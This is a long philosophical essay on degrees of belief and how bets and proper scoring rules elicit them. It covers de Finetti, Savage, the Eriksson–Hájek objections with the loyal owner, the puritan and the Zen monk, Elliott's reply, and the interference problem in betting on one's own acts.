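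Like de Finetti's bets, the squared penalty also shows why probabilities must fit together. Suppose Anna's brother announces 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for dry weather and pays a penalty on each, in pounds. One announcement will be 0.4 from the truth and the other 0.6, so he pays 16 pence plus 36 pence, or 52 pence, whatever happens. If he had announced 0.5 for both, he would have paid 25 pence twice, or 50 pence, whatever happened. *Quasi Conjunction, Quasi Disjunction, T-norms and T-conorms* (2013) calls a set of announcements coherent if no other set would have cost less in some cases and no more in the rest. The coherent sets are the same ones that escape a Dutch book, and *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) reports that this holds for every bounded, continuous and strictly proper rule, not just the squared one.

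### Picking a gamble from a menu

Under the squared penalty, each number that Anna could announce commits her to a different pair of losses.

| Announcement | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stating a 0.7 chance of rain means agreeing to lose 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. Stating 0.9 changes those losses to 0.01 and 0.81. Announcing a probability is therefore choosing a gamble. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) treats a proper scoring rule as a menu of contracts in this way, so that making a prediction means selecting a contract.

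The organiser could even leave out the probabilities. Suppose Anna gets a stack of cards that list only the losses, and she takes the one that reads "lose 9p if it rains, 49p if it stays dry". She has made the same choice as before without mentioning a probability, and an observer who knows that she wants to lose as little as possible on average can infer that her credence in rain is 0.7. When she reports a probability to be scored, the number serves to identify which pair of losses she is choosing.

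The American statistician Leonard Savage worked out the general theory in a 1971 paper, *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*. A graph shows his result for the squared penalty. The lowest expected penalty, p(1 − p), plotted against p, forms an arch that peaks at one half. The expected penalty of any single card is a straight line. For the card labelled 0.7, the line is 0.49 − 0.4p, which touches the arch at p = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else, so that card is the best choice only for someone with a credence of 0.7. The tangents to any smooth arch without straight segments give a strictly proper rule in the same way.

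*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that every decision problem also has an equivalent proper scoring rule. The walker in the first section, for example, did best to take the umbrella if rain was more likely than not. The walker could instead announce a probability of rain to a servant, who packs the umbrella only if the number is above one half. The walker has no reason to lie, but the rule is not strictly proper, since the servant packs the umbrella whether the number is 0.6 or 0.95. Most everyday decisions are like this and reveal only which side of some threshold a credence is on, whereas the squared penalty provides a separate gamble for every number.

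A scored report is therefore a choice in an exact sense, because it selects one gamble from many, and someone who wants to keep their losses down selects it by comparing the expected loss on each. This point has two limits. First, the choice depends on the penalties. Without them, "0.7" and "0.9" lead to no particular losses, so there are no cards to choose from. Second, Anna chooses her announcement, r, and not her degree of belief, p. In the calculation, r varies while p stays fixed, and p determines which cards are better than others. She could improve her position by changing her announcement, but not by choosing to be more confident of rain.

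### Savage's doubts about practice

Savage died in November 1971, a month before the paper came out. Its first nine sections are mathematics, and the tenth is about what happens when scoring rules are used with real people. Sono's Japanese commentary on the tenth section, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes much of it in the original English.

One difficulty is that a small misstatement adds little to the expected penalty. When a credence of p is reported as r, the expected penalty rises by (r − p)², so if Anna says 0.9 instead of 0.7, hers rises by only 0.04. If penalties are in pounds, that is 4 pence, and she might gladly pay it to make her brother take a coat. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), which designs similar menus for statistical testing, notes that whoever sets the payments may control only part of what the other party stands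 to gain or lose.

Raising the stakes would make an expert think harder, as Savage agreed, but it would also bring back Bernoulli's problem. Suppose the penalty is £1 times the squared distance and Anna, who values money by its logarithm, owns exactly £1. If her degree of belief is 0.7 and she announces it, she risks losing 49 pence, nearly half of what she has. She does best to announce about 0.62, which reduces the worst loss to 38 pence. If the penalty were a hundredth as large, her best announcement would be almost exactly 0.7. Savage hoped for "small, or even purely symbolic" payments on top of an expert's ordinary fee. That would work only for experts who already want to give their real opinion, so the penalty would help them do so more than force them to.

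Savage also considered an oil company that asks a geologist about a well. If the company is going to drill anyway, it can offer the geologist shares in the well at various prices, and the purchases will show what yield the geologist expects. But if the company will drill only on a favourable opinion, then after an unfavourable one nobody finds out what was down there, so the company cannot collect the penalty. Savage thought that this obstacle was everywhere, since nobody learns how a patient would have fared after an operation that the surgeon decided against. The geologist still has an opinion about the well and can state it, but without the gamble, stating it is not a choice in the sense of the menu.

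He thought scoring rules were a promising way to find out one's own probabilities. People's first reactions are often vague and change a good deal once they consider the implications. Those who had practised with scoring rules generally felt that this helped them reach a definite number faster. De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, had been more confident, writing that a person's own belief "cannot be unknown to oneself".

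Vague beliefs are also a problem for the mathematics. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the classical rules assume a forecaster who maximises expected utility and whose belief is a single probability distribution. If Anna thinks only that rain is between 60 and 80 per cent likely, the squared penalty still requires her to announce one number. Her opinion rules out 0.3 but does not favour 0.7 over 0.65, so choosing between those two is an act that her belief does not determine.

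### Did de Finetti define probability or measure it?

Whether a scored report is more than a choice guided by a belief depends on whether the bet or penalty defines the credence or measures it. On the first reading, having a credence of 0.7 just means choosing the card, while on the second, the choice is evidence of a credence distinct from it. De Finetti wrote sentences that support both readings.

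Some of de Finetti's statements suggest that he was defining degrees of belief. He wrote that probability "ought to be operationally defined" by reference to experiments that are at least conceivable, as physicists after Mach, Einstein and Bridgman had defined their quantities. *Theory of Probability* also describes a scheme of decisions that reveals the value which, "by definition", he will call a person's prevision. Prevision was his word for an expected value, and the prevision of an event is its probability. Other statements suggest that he was measuring degrees of belief. He had written in the 1951 paper that the subjective theory uses bets "for the measurement of the degree of belief". *Theory of Probability* explains an operational definition as one based on a criterion for measuring. The criterion uses decisions, which are directly observable, to test a person's opinions, "which are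 not directly observable".

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in a 2007 paper, are among those who read de Finetti as an operationalist, someone who defines a degree of belief by the betting procedure. But, as they noticed, he worried that the changing value of money and people's indifference to small bets would distort the results, and such worries make no sense if the results are correct by definition. Berkovitz uses the same observation to argue that de Finetti never meant to define probability in the philosophers' sense. The fear that a bookmaker would tempt people to hide their actual probabilities is an even clearer case. When Anna asks 85 pence for a ticket that she thinks is worth 70, she has something to hide only if her credence is not simply the price she names.

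Berkovitz also cites de Finetti's move to the squared penalty as evidence. If the procedure defined "probability", replacing it should have changed the word's meaning, but Berkovitz finds no sign in the texts that de Finetti thought it had. De Finetti seems to have thought he had found a better way to measure probability.

The mathematical equivalence of the two procedures concerns only which sets of numbers are coherent, so it does not show, as a defender of the operational reading might claim, that nothing needed changing. Announcing 0.85 for rain and 0.15 for dry weather is as coherent as announcing 0.7 and 0.3, and Anna has reason to announce the first pair to the bookmaker and the second under the penalty. If each procedure defined her credence, she would have two different credences in the same proposition at the same moment.

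Berkovitz also claims more generally that no single operation can both define a quantity and measure it. A voltmeter can give a wrong reading because the battery has a voltage before anyone connects it. But if a metal rod in Paris defines the metre, nobody can discover that the rod is too short by measuring it against itself. A person who asks whether a bet has given the right value for someone's credence is assuming that the bet measures the credence rather than defines it.

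One possible compromise is that people might already find some things more likely than others, and the bet might measure that ordering while defining the numbers. De Finetti gave this idea some support in 1937, when he started from such comparisons, called them the everyday notion of probability, and found the definition based on bets "somewhat too concrete and perhaps artificial". Berkovitz replies that the numbers produced by betting need not match the original ordering. He adds that people often have no opinion about an event until someone offers them a bet on it and they have to form one.

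That last remark is also a problem for a simple measurement view, which assumes that a credence exists before the bet measures it, as a battery's voltage exists before a voltmeter reads it. If Anna has never thought about the weather in Lima and someone asks her to bet on it, she may not yet have a credence to report. But she still thinks about the season and the coast and arrives at some degree of confidence before she names a price based on it. The offer of a bet may have caused her to form the belief, but the price she names is still distinct from that belief, and she can shade the price if she thinks she knows which side the bookmaker will take.

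On balance the texts favour measurement, at least for the later de Finetti, on whom Berkovitz concentrates. The earlier writings are less clear, and de Finetti, a mathematician, may not have cared about the distinction as philosophers draw it. In another passage from 1951, he objected to statisticians' saying that a test led them to "accept" a hypothesis, because what they really decide on is an action. The action may be exactly the one they would take if they knew the hypothesis to be true, he wrote, but the connection "cannot turn into an identification". He was discussing hypothesis tests and not degrees of belief, so the passage does not settle the matter, but it would be odd for someone who insisted on that difference to equate naming a price with having an opinion.

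### What follows for the bettor

On the strictest operational reading, the announcement made under the penalty constitutes the credence. Anna then has no degree of belief in rain until she announces one, so she can neither lie nor be mistaken about her own opinion. This reading makes a probability report an act by definition, but the theory of proper scoring rules then has nothing left to study. Its central result is that people do best by announcing the credence they hold. If that credence is whatever they announce, the result is true of every penalty, including the plain distance that led Anna to claim certainty.

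A more moderate operationalist can say that Anna's credence is the number she would announce if the penalty were in force. Her credence is then a disposition, like the traveller's, and she can describe it in an unscored remark about the weather without picking a card. But the operationalist has to specify the penalty carefully, because Anna would announce 0.7 if a penny were at stake and 0.62 if her last pound were. The natural reason to prefer the penny is that it distorts her answer less, and an operationalist who gives that reason has started to treat the penalty as an instrument for measuring her credence.

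If the procedure measures a credence, that credence exists before the person reports it, and the report may not match it. The scored report is then both a choice and evidence of the credence, but it is good evidence only if the scoring rule makes an honest report the most attractive option.

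## The loyal owner, the puritan and the monk: belief without matching bets

De Finetti's squared penalty gives Anna no reason to announce a number other than her credence. It would not work on the people in three examples from *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, the 2007 paper by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. One bets out of loyalty, one refuses to bet, and one does not care what happens. All three have beliefs, but nobody could infer them from their bets.

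### Loyalty and scruples

Suppose the owner of a football team privately gives it a 5 per cent chance of winning the cup but, out of loyalty, pays 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it does. If actual bets fix credences, his credence is at least 0.5, which is far too high. His dispositions to bet do not help, because he would buy such a ticket whenever anyone offered it. He would also never bet against the team, so there is no price at which he would be willing to take either side of the bet. He therefore has no betting rate by Rabinowicz and Eriksson's definition, and anyone who equates credences with betting rates must conclude that he has no opinion about the cup.

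Measuring the stakes in utility gives a better answer. The ticket is both a gamble on the cup and a show of support. If showing support is worth 45 pence to the owner, a ticket with an expected payoff of 5 pence is worth 50 pence to him. But the purchase would fit equally well with a credence of 0.3 and a show of support worth 20 pence. An observer would have to learn separately how much the owner values showing support before inferring his credence from the bet.

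The puritan thinks gambling is wrong and turns down every bet. If actual bets or dispositions to bet fix credences, she has none, since she would refuse a bet at any odds. Asking how she would bet without her scruples may not reveal her current credences, because whatever changed her mind about gambling might change her other opinions too.

Looser versions of the betting view can accommodate the puritan. She can think that 70 pence would be a fair price for Anna's ticket without being willing to pay it, and Howson and Urbach require only that kind of judgement. Ramsey's traveller could be a puritan too, because walking across a field to ask the way is not the kind of gambling she objects to. Her preferences about roads and umbrellas still depend on how likely she thinks various things are. Her case therefore counts against defining credences by bets, but not against defining them by preferences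 more generally.

### Why a credence cannot be the bet

Eriksson and Hájek also argue that credences are supposed to explain bets, so a credence must be something other than the bet it explains. We learn something when we are told that Anna paid 60 pence for her ticket because she was 70 per cent confident of rain. If her confidence consisted in buying the ticket, we would learn only that she bought it because she bought it.

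This seems decisive if credences are actual bets. It is less so if they are dispositions, because dispositions can explain things up to a point. Saying that someone died because the arsenic they ate is poisonous at least rules out other causes of death. But we can still ask what makes arsenic poisonous, and likewise what makes Anna ready to pay 60 pence. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of the belief, which leaves room for an answer.

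### When a pound is worth more if it rains

A different problem affects people who bet willingly and care only about what they can win. Suppose Anna's brother runs a market stall that takes very little on wet days, so an extra pound is worth twice as much to him if it rains. His credence in rain is 0.2. If he buys a £1 ticket on rain at a price of q pounds, he gains 1 − q if it rains and loses q if it does not. The price is exactly right for him when the expected gain in value equals the expected loss:

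0.2 × 2 × (1 − q) = 0.8 × 1 × q

This gives 0.4 = 1.2q, so q is one third. He would buy or sell at about 33 pence, and anyone who took that price as his credence would overestimate his credence by more than 13 percentage points.

The remedies from earlier cases do not help here. Smaller stakes reduced the distortion when Anna had only a pound, but even a penny is worth twice as much to her brother in the rain. A bookmaker could not make a Dutch book against him either, because his price for a ticket on dry weather is two thirds and the two prices add up to £1. The squared penalty also fails, because if losing money hurts him twice as much when it rains, he minimises his expected loss of value by announcing one third.

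Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, examines a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Smith is a surgeon and his wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. If she lives, $x is worth x to him. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change what the money is worth to him.

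| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Value of $x to him then | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | Which outcome he thinks likelier depends on the size of the prize |
| Ascetic, and would rather not have money | −x | Her death is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated, and indifferent to money | The same for every x | Her death has no chance of happening |
| Downhearted | x/2 | She is twice as likely to live as to die |

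In fact, the ascetic thinks she has one chance in three of dying, and the other three think she has one in two. The first two husbands' bets can be recognized as misleading because they violate the conditions that Savage's representation theorem places on preferences. The bets of the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of these conditions, so a decision theorist would confidently derive the wrong credence from those bets.

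### Nau's reply

The decision theorist Robert Nau, in *Research Summary*, accepts that money bets reveal a person's probability for an event multiplied by the value of extra money to them if it happens. Finance theorists call the results "risk neutral probabilities". Nau argues that decision analysts and economists don't, in principle, need to separate the two factors, because the distortion cancels out when they compare the expected utilities of different decisions.

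For the brother's own decisions about money, his betting rate, which mixes belief and value, is more useful than his true credence. Suppose he can pay 30 pence for a cover that will save £1 worth of stock at the market stall if it rains. At his betting rate of one third, the cover is worth about 33 pence, so he should buy it. Calculating with belief and value kept separate gives the same answer, since the benefit is 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 and the cost is 0.3 × (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.36. If he simply multiplied £1 by his true credence of 0.2, he would value the cover at 20 pence and wrongly decide not to buy it.

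The betting rate is less useful to other people. Mrs Smith wants to know how likely she is to survive, and her downhearted husband's betting rate of two thirds reflects how little he would enjoy money without her. Baccelli calls replies like Nau's radical because they give up on identifying beliefs and aim only to predict behaviour, which seems right. Nau shows that a theory of choice can do without pure credences, but someone who asks an expert for an opinion still wants the expert's pure credence.

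Baccelli prefers a method due to the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which Mr Smith answers a second set of questions. Would he rather have $50 and a successful operation or $100 and a failed one? Would he accept a lottery between such outcomes in which the chance of her survival is fixed at, say, 60 per cent? Because the questions stipulate the probabilities, his answers don't depend on his own opinion of her chances. They show how much money is worth to him if she survives and if she dies, and the experimenter can then correct his bets for the difference. The downhearted husband bets as if survival were twice as likely as death, and money is worth twice as much to him if she survives, so he must think the two equally likely.

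As Baccelli points out, nobody could choose between these outcomes, since Mr Smith does not decide whether his wife lives. The method works only if he has preferences between outcomes he could never choose between. So even those who derive credences from preferences cannot always derive them from choices, and the view that credences are a matter of preference does not imply that they are a matter of choice.

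### The monk

Unlike the devastated husband, who is indifferent to money in one event, Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk has no preferences at all, so there is no point in asking him to bet. Yet he looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. Eriksson and Hájek write that if such a monk is conceptually possible, then "any account that conceptually ties degrees of belief to preferences ...".

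The monk is a more serious problem than the owner or the puritan because even the versions that use utility fail for him. Ramsey's formula divides one difference in value by another. All outcomes have the same value for the monk, so the formula gives 0/0. Karni and Schmeidler's questions wouldn't reveal his degrees of belief either, because he would be equally happy with any answer.

One can doubt that anyone could be indifferent between the end of all suffering and a kick in the shins. But *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) had already suggested a way to imagine a similar being. It describes someone who comes to care less and less about more and more things. If this continued until nothing mattered to them, it does not seem that they would have lost all their beliefs along the way.

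### Credence without a definition

Eriksson and Hájek conclude that "degree of belief", or credence, is a primitive concept, one that nobody can define in more basic terms. A primitive concept need not be mysterious. Geometry does not define points, but its axioms relate them to lines and planes, and people learn what points are from those relations. A primitivist can likewise say that credences respond to evidence and guide decisions, and that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, without claiming that credence consists in any of this. On this view the owner, the puritan and the monk are unsurprising, since each lacks one of the usual links between credence and behaviour.

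But primitivism leaves more to explain. It seems to make sense to say that one person is twice as confident of rain as another, and we would like to know what about their states of mind makes that true. Ramsey could say that a prize awarded only if it rains keeps twice as much of its value for the first person as for the second. A primitivist needs another account, perhaps one that starts from judgements that one thing is more likely than another.

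Interpretationists try to say more about what beliefs are without tying each one to a bet. In *Radical interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. These facts include how Karl would behave in other circumstances as well as what he does. On this view, Karl's credences and desires are the ones that make the best sense of him. A good interpretation makes his behaviour reasonable given his beliefs and desires. It also gives him beliefs that fit his evidence and desires that are intelligible in someone who has lived his life.

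Eriksson and Hájek reject this account too. The monk's indifference is compatible with any set of credences, so his behaviour cannot show which interpretation is best. A defender of Lewis can appeal to the monk's evidence, since a man with a clear view of Everest presumably believes that he is looking at Everest. But then the evidence alone determines his credences, and two monks with the same evidence would have to have the same credences. An interpreter who looks for reasonable beliefs may also explain away real confusion. Lewis did not require Karl to be perfectly rational, but the more irrationality an interpreter allows, the more interpretations will fit.

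### What else beliefs do

Christensen objects to singling out the link with preference in the first place. A man in a film grows more frightened as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in his house. A friend is sad because she thinks she probably won't get a job, an athlete performs badly because he expects to fail, and patients often improve because they are confident that their pills work. None of these effects seems to involve weighing options. The placebo effect certainly does not come from patients choosing what would be best if the pill were real.

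These effects also go together. Someone who is ready to bet that there is an intruder in the house will usually be afraid, and will say so if asked. If the belief were just the readiness to bet, it would be a mystery why fear so reliably accompanied it. The obvious explanation is that a single state of mind produces all three. This adds to Eriksson and Hájek's point about explanation, because it shows that we lose an explanation if we equate credences with dispositions to bet, as we do if we equate them with actual bets.

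Christensen's argument applies to ordinary people with ordinary preferences, and it is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the monk. The argument is compatible with two views of what credences are, and Christensen does not choose between them. Credences may be partly constituted by all their typical causes and effects together, as functionalists think. Or they may be like the unobservable entities of physics, which scientists know through their effects but do not define by them.

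### Elliott's defence

In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) gives the fullest reply to both arguments. He defends the preference-centred view, which he takes to consist of three claims: that guiding preferences is one of the most central things credences do, that nobody can say what it is to have a credence without mentioning this role, and that this role is uniquely important in explaining why numbers between 0 and 1 are a suitable measure of credence.

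Suppose two monks, Zee and Zed, both want nothing, but Zee is 70 per cent confident that it will rain in the valley and Zed is 40 per cent confident. Their preferences are identical, because neither has any, so Elliott begins by conceding that a person's actual preferences do not always determine their credences. He thinks few defenders of the preference-centred view ever believed otherwise. Ramsey's method, for example, requires the person to prefer some outcome to another, so it never applied to the monk.

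He adds that declaring such monks impossible would not help, because people with ordinary preferences can also have the same preferences but different credences. He calls this the problem of the "non-denominational monk". For example, two walkers who would take an umbrella at any credence in rain above one half, and who have preferences about little else, could have the same preferences but different credences above one half. Representation theorems avoid this problem only by assuming that people have preferences over an enormous range of options, most of which nobody has ever considered.

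Lewis later suggested looking at how someone's preferences would change if they received new evidence. That does not separate Zee from Zed, because both would remain indifferent whatever they learned. Elliott proposes varying their desires instead. He illustrates this with Robo, a robot built to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. Robo has two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", and each can be in many states. An observer cannot tell what the bel compartment represents from Robo's current preferences, because several combinations of states produce the same ones. But the observer can hold bel fixed, put des in each of its possible states, and record the resulting preferences. This gives a map of everything that one state of belief could lead Robo to prefer.

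Elliott's key assumption is that different credences always have different maps. Suppose someone gave Zee and Zed the same three desires, with outcome A worth 1, B worth 0 and C worth 0.7. The monks then choose between C for certain and a bet that gives A if it rains and B if it does not. The bet is worth 0.7 to Zee, who is indifferent, and 0.4 to Zed, who prefers C. The two monks therefore differ in what they would prefer if they had desires, even though neither has any.

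Human brains are messier than Robo, and no decision theory describes them exactly. Elliott therefore requires only that a state fit the role of a credence well enough, and he judges this by what the state does in a typical, well-functioning member of the species. He follows Lewis (1983), who conceded in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that his original account had treated Karl too much in isolation. A state that has stopped guiding one person's preferences can still be a belief, because the same state guides other people's preferences.

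In reply to Christensen, Elliott agrees that roles other than guiding preferences matter, but gives them less weight. In his simplified model, guiding preferences has a weight of 3, two other roles have weights of 2 and 1, and a state needs a total of at least 4 to count as a credence. The two other roles add up to only 3, so a credence must guide preferences and fill at least one of them. His example is a child who has no evidence of a werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one. People conclude that the child believes in the werewolf, so they seem to give behaviour priority over evidence.

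### How much of the objection remains

Elliott answers the monk objection as Eriksson and Hájek present it. They concluded that if the monk is possible, every account that conceptually ties credences to preferences is false. Elliott describes such an account that allows for the monk, because it ties the monk's credences to the preferences he would have if his desires were different. But Elliott gives up the idea that one can read someone's credences off their preferences, even in favourable cases. He also says that Ramsey's formula is not a good definition of credence. His account is far from the betting interpretation, and it does not support the claim that having or reporting a credence is a choice.

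The market stall causes more trouble for Elliott than the monk does. With a credence of 0.2 in rain and money worth double when it rains, the stallholder makes the same bets as someone with a credence of one third to whom money is always worth the same. More generally, Baccelli cites Karni's observation that one can multiply the probability of each event by any positive factor, rescale the results to add up to 1, and divide the utilities in that event by the same factor, without changing any preference between bets. So if Robo's des compartment can make a prize worth more in wet weather than in dry, a credence of one third could produce every preference that a credence of 0.2 could. The two maps are then identical, and Elliott's assumption fails. He does not claim to have proved it, and he says that it depends on the decision theory and on which desires are allowed. He could save it by treating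 "a pound in the rain" and "a pound in the dry" as different outcomes and including preferences between them, as Karni and Schmeidler do. He has no objection to preferences that are not choices, so he can do this, but it takes his view even further from betting.

Christensen had anticipated part of the defence, the suggestion that a being without preferences would still be disposed to form them if it acquired desires. He answered that the being might be incapable of acquiring desires, or that acquiring them might destroy or drastically alter its beliefs. Elliott can deal with a human monk in this condition by looking at what the same brain state does in other humans, who have desires, but he has no such answer for a species whose members never want anything.

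The weights are also open to dispute. If all three roles had a weight of 2, any two would be enough and guiding preferences would no longer be necessary. The example of the child and the werewolf does not settle the matter, because the child is presumably also frightened, and fear is one of Christensen's own examples. Elliott's better argument is that only the link with preference explains why credences have their numerical structure. He acknowledges that others try to derive the numbers from comparisons of confidence, but does not try to refute them in this paper. Even if he is right, it follows only that preferences are the best guide to how strong a belief is. A state without the link might still be a belief whose strength is hard to measure.

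### A speaker who wants nothing

Suppose a hiker asks about the mountain and the monk answers, "I'm 90 per cent sure it's Everest." All results are equally good to the monk, so he cannot have said 90 rather than 80 because he preferred its results. His answer is therefore not a choice in the decision theorist's sense.

If credences are betting rates, the monk also has nothing to report. He is indifferent between buying and selling a ticket on Everest at any price, so no particular price is his betting rate, and "90 per cent" describes nothing. Nau's approach gives the number no role either, because no decision matters to the monk. The hiker, who has decisions to make, may still find it useful.

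An interpretationist can credit the monk with a high degree of belief if he has a good view of the mountain and knows the region. His saying "90 per cent" is little extra evidence of this belief, because an interpreter normally explains what people say partly by what they want, such as to be helpful or to tell the truth, and the monk wants neither.

For a primitivist, the monk may well be 90 per cent confident and may be expressing that confidence when he speaks, but it is hard to tell whether he is. The other roles Christensen gives to degrees of belief offer some evidence. If the monk lowers his number when he notices that his map is out of date, and is surprised to learn that the mountain is K2, then he has a state that behaves like a belief.

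On Elliott's account, whether the monk's answer is accurate depends on what the state behind it would lead him to do if he came to want something, such as a photograph of Everest. If he would then point his camera across the valley, and would put up with about as much trouble to do so as a 90 per cent chance justifies, his answer is accurate. Elliott and Christensen disagree about a being that has never wanted anything, never could, and has no relatives that want anything. However well its numbers followed the evidence, Elliott would have to deny that they expressed credences, because the state behind them lacks the one role he considers essential. Christensen thinks it is coherent to suppose that such a being represents the world in degrees.

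## The insomniac, the chooser and the jumper: when betting or believing changes the event

The owner, the puritan and the monk have unusual desires, but someone who wants money and likes a bet may also lack a price that matches their credence, because the bet can change the event. Suppose Tom always falls asleep in the end and is 95 per cent confident that he will tonight. A ticket that paid a million dollars if he slept would probably keep him awake. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines himself with such a bet, still awake at five in the morning and ordering himself to fall asleep. If Tom thinks he would have only a 40 per cent chance of sleeping if he held the ticket, he should pay at most 40 cents for each dollar of the prize, even if every dollar is worth the same to him.

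Tom's low price depends on how likely he thinks he would be to sleep with a fortune at stake. Nobody has offered him a ticket, so his credence that he will sleep tonight is a different one, and the low price does not show that he doubts it.

### What the price depends on

Rabinowicz and Eriksson call this the interference problem. The longer version of their paper, *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), identifies the credence that guides a rational bettor on a proposition A:

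Cr(A would be true if I bet on it, given that I have the chance to bet on it)

A bet is acceptable if its price, as a share of the stake, is no higher than this number. The number is guaranteed to equal Cr(A), the bettor's plain credence in A, only if betting would not affect whether A is true and having the chance to bet is not evidence for or against A.

Tom's bet would affect whether he sleeps, because trying to sleep keeps people awake. Someone who bets on being happy next week may be less happy because they worry about losing, or happier because they look forward to winning. In other cases, the chance to bet is evidence about the event. If a stranger who has just looked at a radar image is keen to sell Anna a ticket on rain, she has reason to think rain is less likely than she thought.

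Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, whom Rabinowicz and Eriksson discuss, thought Anna's case was harmless because her price still matches her credence after she hears the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the betting interpretation should also cover the credences people have before anyone offers them a bet, which are the ones an experimenter wants to find out. Price and credence can also differ after the offer, as an example from Bradley and Leitgeb shows. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and will offer you a ticket on heads, but if the coin is going to land heads, all the money in the bet will secretly be swapped for forgeries. You are still 50 per cent confident of heads, but you should pay nothing for the ticket, because you could lose real money and win only fakes.

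Taking a bet can be evidence about its outcome without affecting it. Suppose Anna is confident that she is not a gambler, and her brother offers her a ticket that pays if she is right. Buying it would be some evidence that she is wrong. Evidential decision theorists think she should take this into account, because they judge an act partly by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theorists judge an act only by what it would bring about, and buying one ticket would not turn Anna into a gambler, so they think she should pay up to her present credence. Rabinowicz and Eriksson's formula follows the causal theory, so it counts Tom's sleepless night and the stranger's offer as interference, but not Anna's ticket.

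Interference also makes it doubtful that people have betting rates, since a betting rate requires exactly one price at which someone would take either side of a bet. Suppose the stranger's offer to sell a ticket lowers Anna's credence in rain to 0.6, but an offer to buy one from her would raise it to 0.8. She would then buy only below 60 pence and sell only above 80, so there is no price at which she would do both. Tom would buy a ticket on his sleeping at anything up to 40 cents on the dollar. If he sold one, he could drink coffee all night, and if he thought that this left only a 10 per cent chance of dozing off, he would sell at anything above 10 cents. He would therefore take either side at any price between 10 and 40 cents, far below his credence of 0.95.

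### Ramsey's charge and the ways out

Ramsey saw the difficulty in 1926. He compared offering a bet to measuring an electric field by putting a charge in it and observing the force on the charge. This does not always work, because "the introduction of the charge would change the distribution to be measured". Physicists reduce the disturbance by using a very small charge. Small stakes would similarly help Tom, who would probably not lie awake over a penny. They would help Anna less, because a stranger with a radar image may know just as much even if the tickets sell for a penny.

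If bets only measure credences, interference is a fault in the instrument, and all instruments have limits. A thermometer, for example, is reliable only over a certain range of temperatures. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that bets have no corresponding range of propositions, because an offer could be evidence about anything. They are right about propositions, but an experimenter can control the circumstances of the bet instead. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, mentions offers generated at random. If Anna knows that a computer picked the bet by chance, the offer gives her no evidence about the rain, and her ticket cannot affect the weather. Random offers would not help in Tom's case, where the interference comes from holding the ticket. So bets can measure some credences well and others badly, which is a serious objection to defining credences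 by bets but not to using bets as evidence of them.

Someone who defines credences as dispositions to bet can also reply that Tom is disposed to pay 95 cents on the dollar but loses this disposition as soon as anyone tests it. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish. In the standard example, a wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but a circuit-breaker would open at the first touch, so no current would ever flow. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the reply attractive, but they think it strange for interference with a disposition to be normal rather than exceptional. The reply also gives up the main advantage of bets, which is that people can observe them.

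Sebastian Enqvist suggested to Rabinowicz and Eriksson a more elaborate solution, in which a double of Tom in another world, exactly like him until now, bets on whether the real Tom will sleep. The double's ticket cannot keep the real Tom awake, so the double may well pay 95 cents on the dollar. However, the double might learn something from being offered the bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson also point out that we can tell the double's bet gives the right number only because we already understand what Tom's credence is, so the bet does not explain what it is for Tom to be 95 per cent confident.

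They prefer to define beliefs by two functions, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour. On this account credence and betting are still connected, but the belief that guides a bet on A may not be the belief in A. Tom bases his price on his belief about what would happen if he held the ticket.

### A ticket on one's own choice

Tom cannot fall asleep at will. Betting interferes more when people can decide the event they are betting on. Suppose Anna is choosing between a concert worth 10 units of utility to her and a swim worth 6. While she is deciding, her brother offers her tickets that pay if she swims, with prices and prizes in the same units. Since the concert is worth 4 more than the swim, a ticket is worth buying only if its net gain, the prize minus the price, is more than 4.

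| Prize if she swims | Price | Price as a share of the prize | Net gain | Value of swimming with the ticket | Anna's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 5 | 11 | Buy and swim |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 2 | 8 | Refuse and go to the concert |
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 10 | 16 | Buy and swim |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 9.6 | Refuse and go to the concert |

Anna accepts one ticket at two thirds of the prize and refuses another at the same rate. She would pay nine tenths of a prize of 100 but not one tenth of a prize of 4. These decisions make sense as choices between two evenings, but not as measures of how confident she is that she will swim. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made this point in 1977, arguing that a bet on one's own act is attractive because of the net gain, not the odds.

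Tickets on the concert give an equally odd result. If a ticket that pays 5 costs 4.90, going to the concert with it is worth 10.10, more than the concert alone. The same is true at any price below 5, and at exactly 5 she loses nothing by buying the ticket and going. So she would pay up to 5, and anyone who took this price as a measure of her credence would conclude that she was certain of going. But she would pay as much if she had been undecided a moment earlier and would have put her chance of going at 60 per cent.

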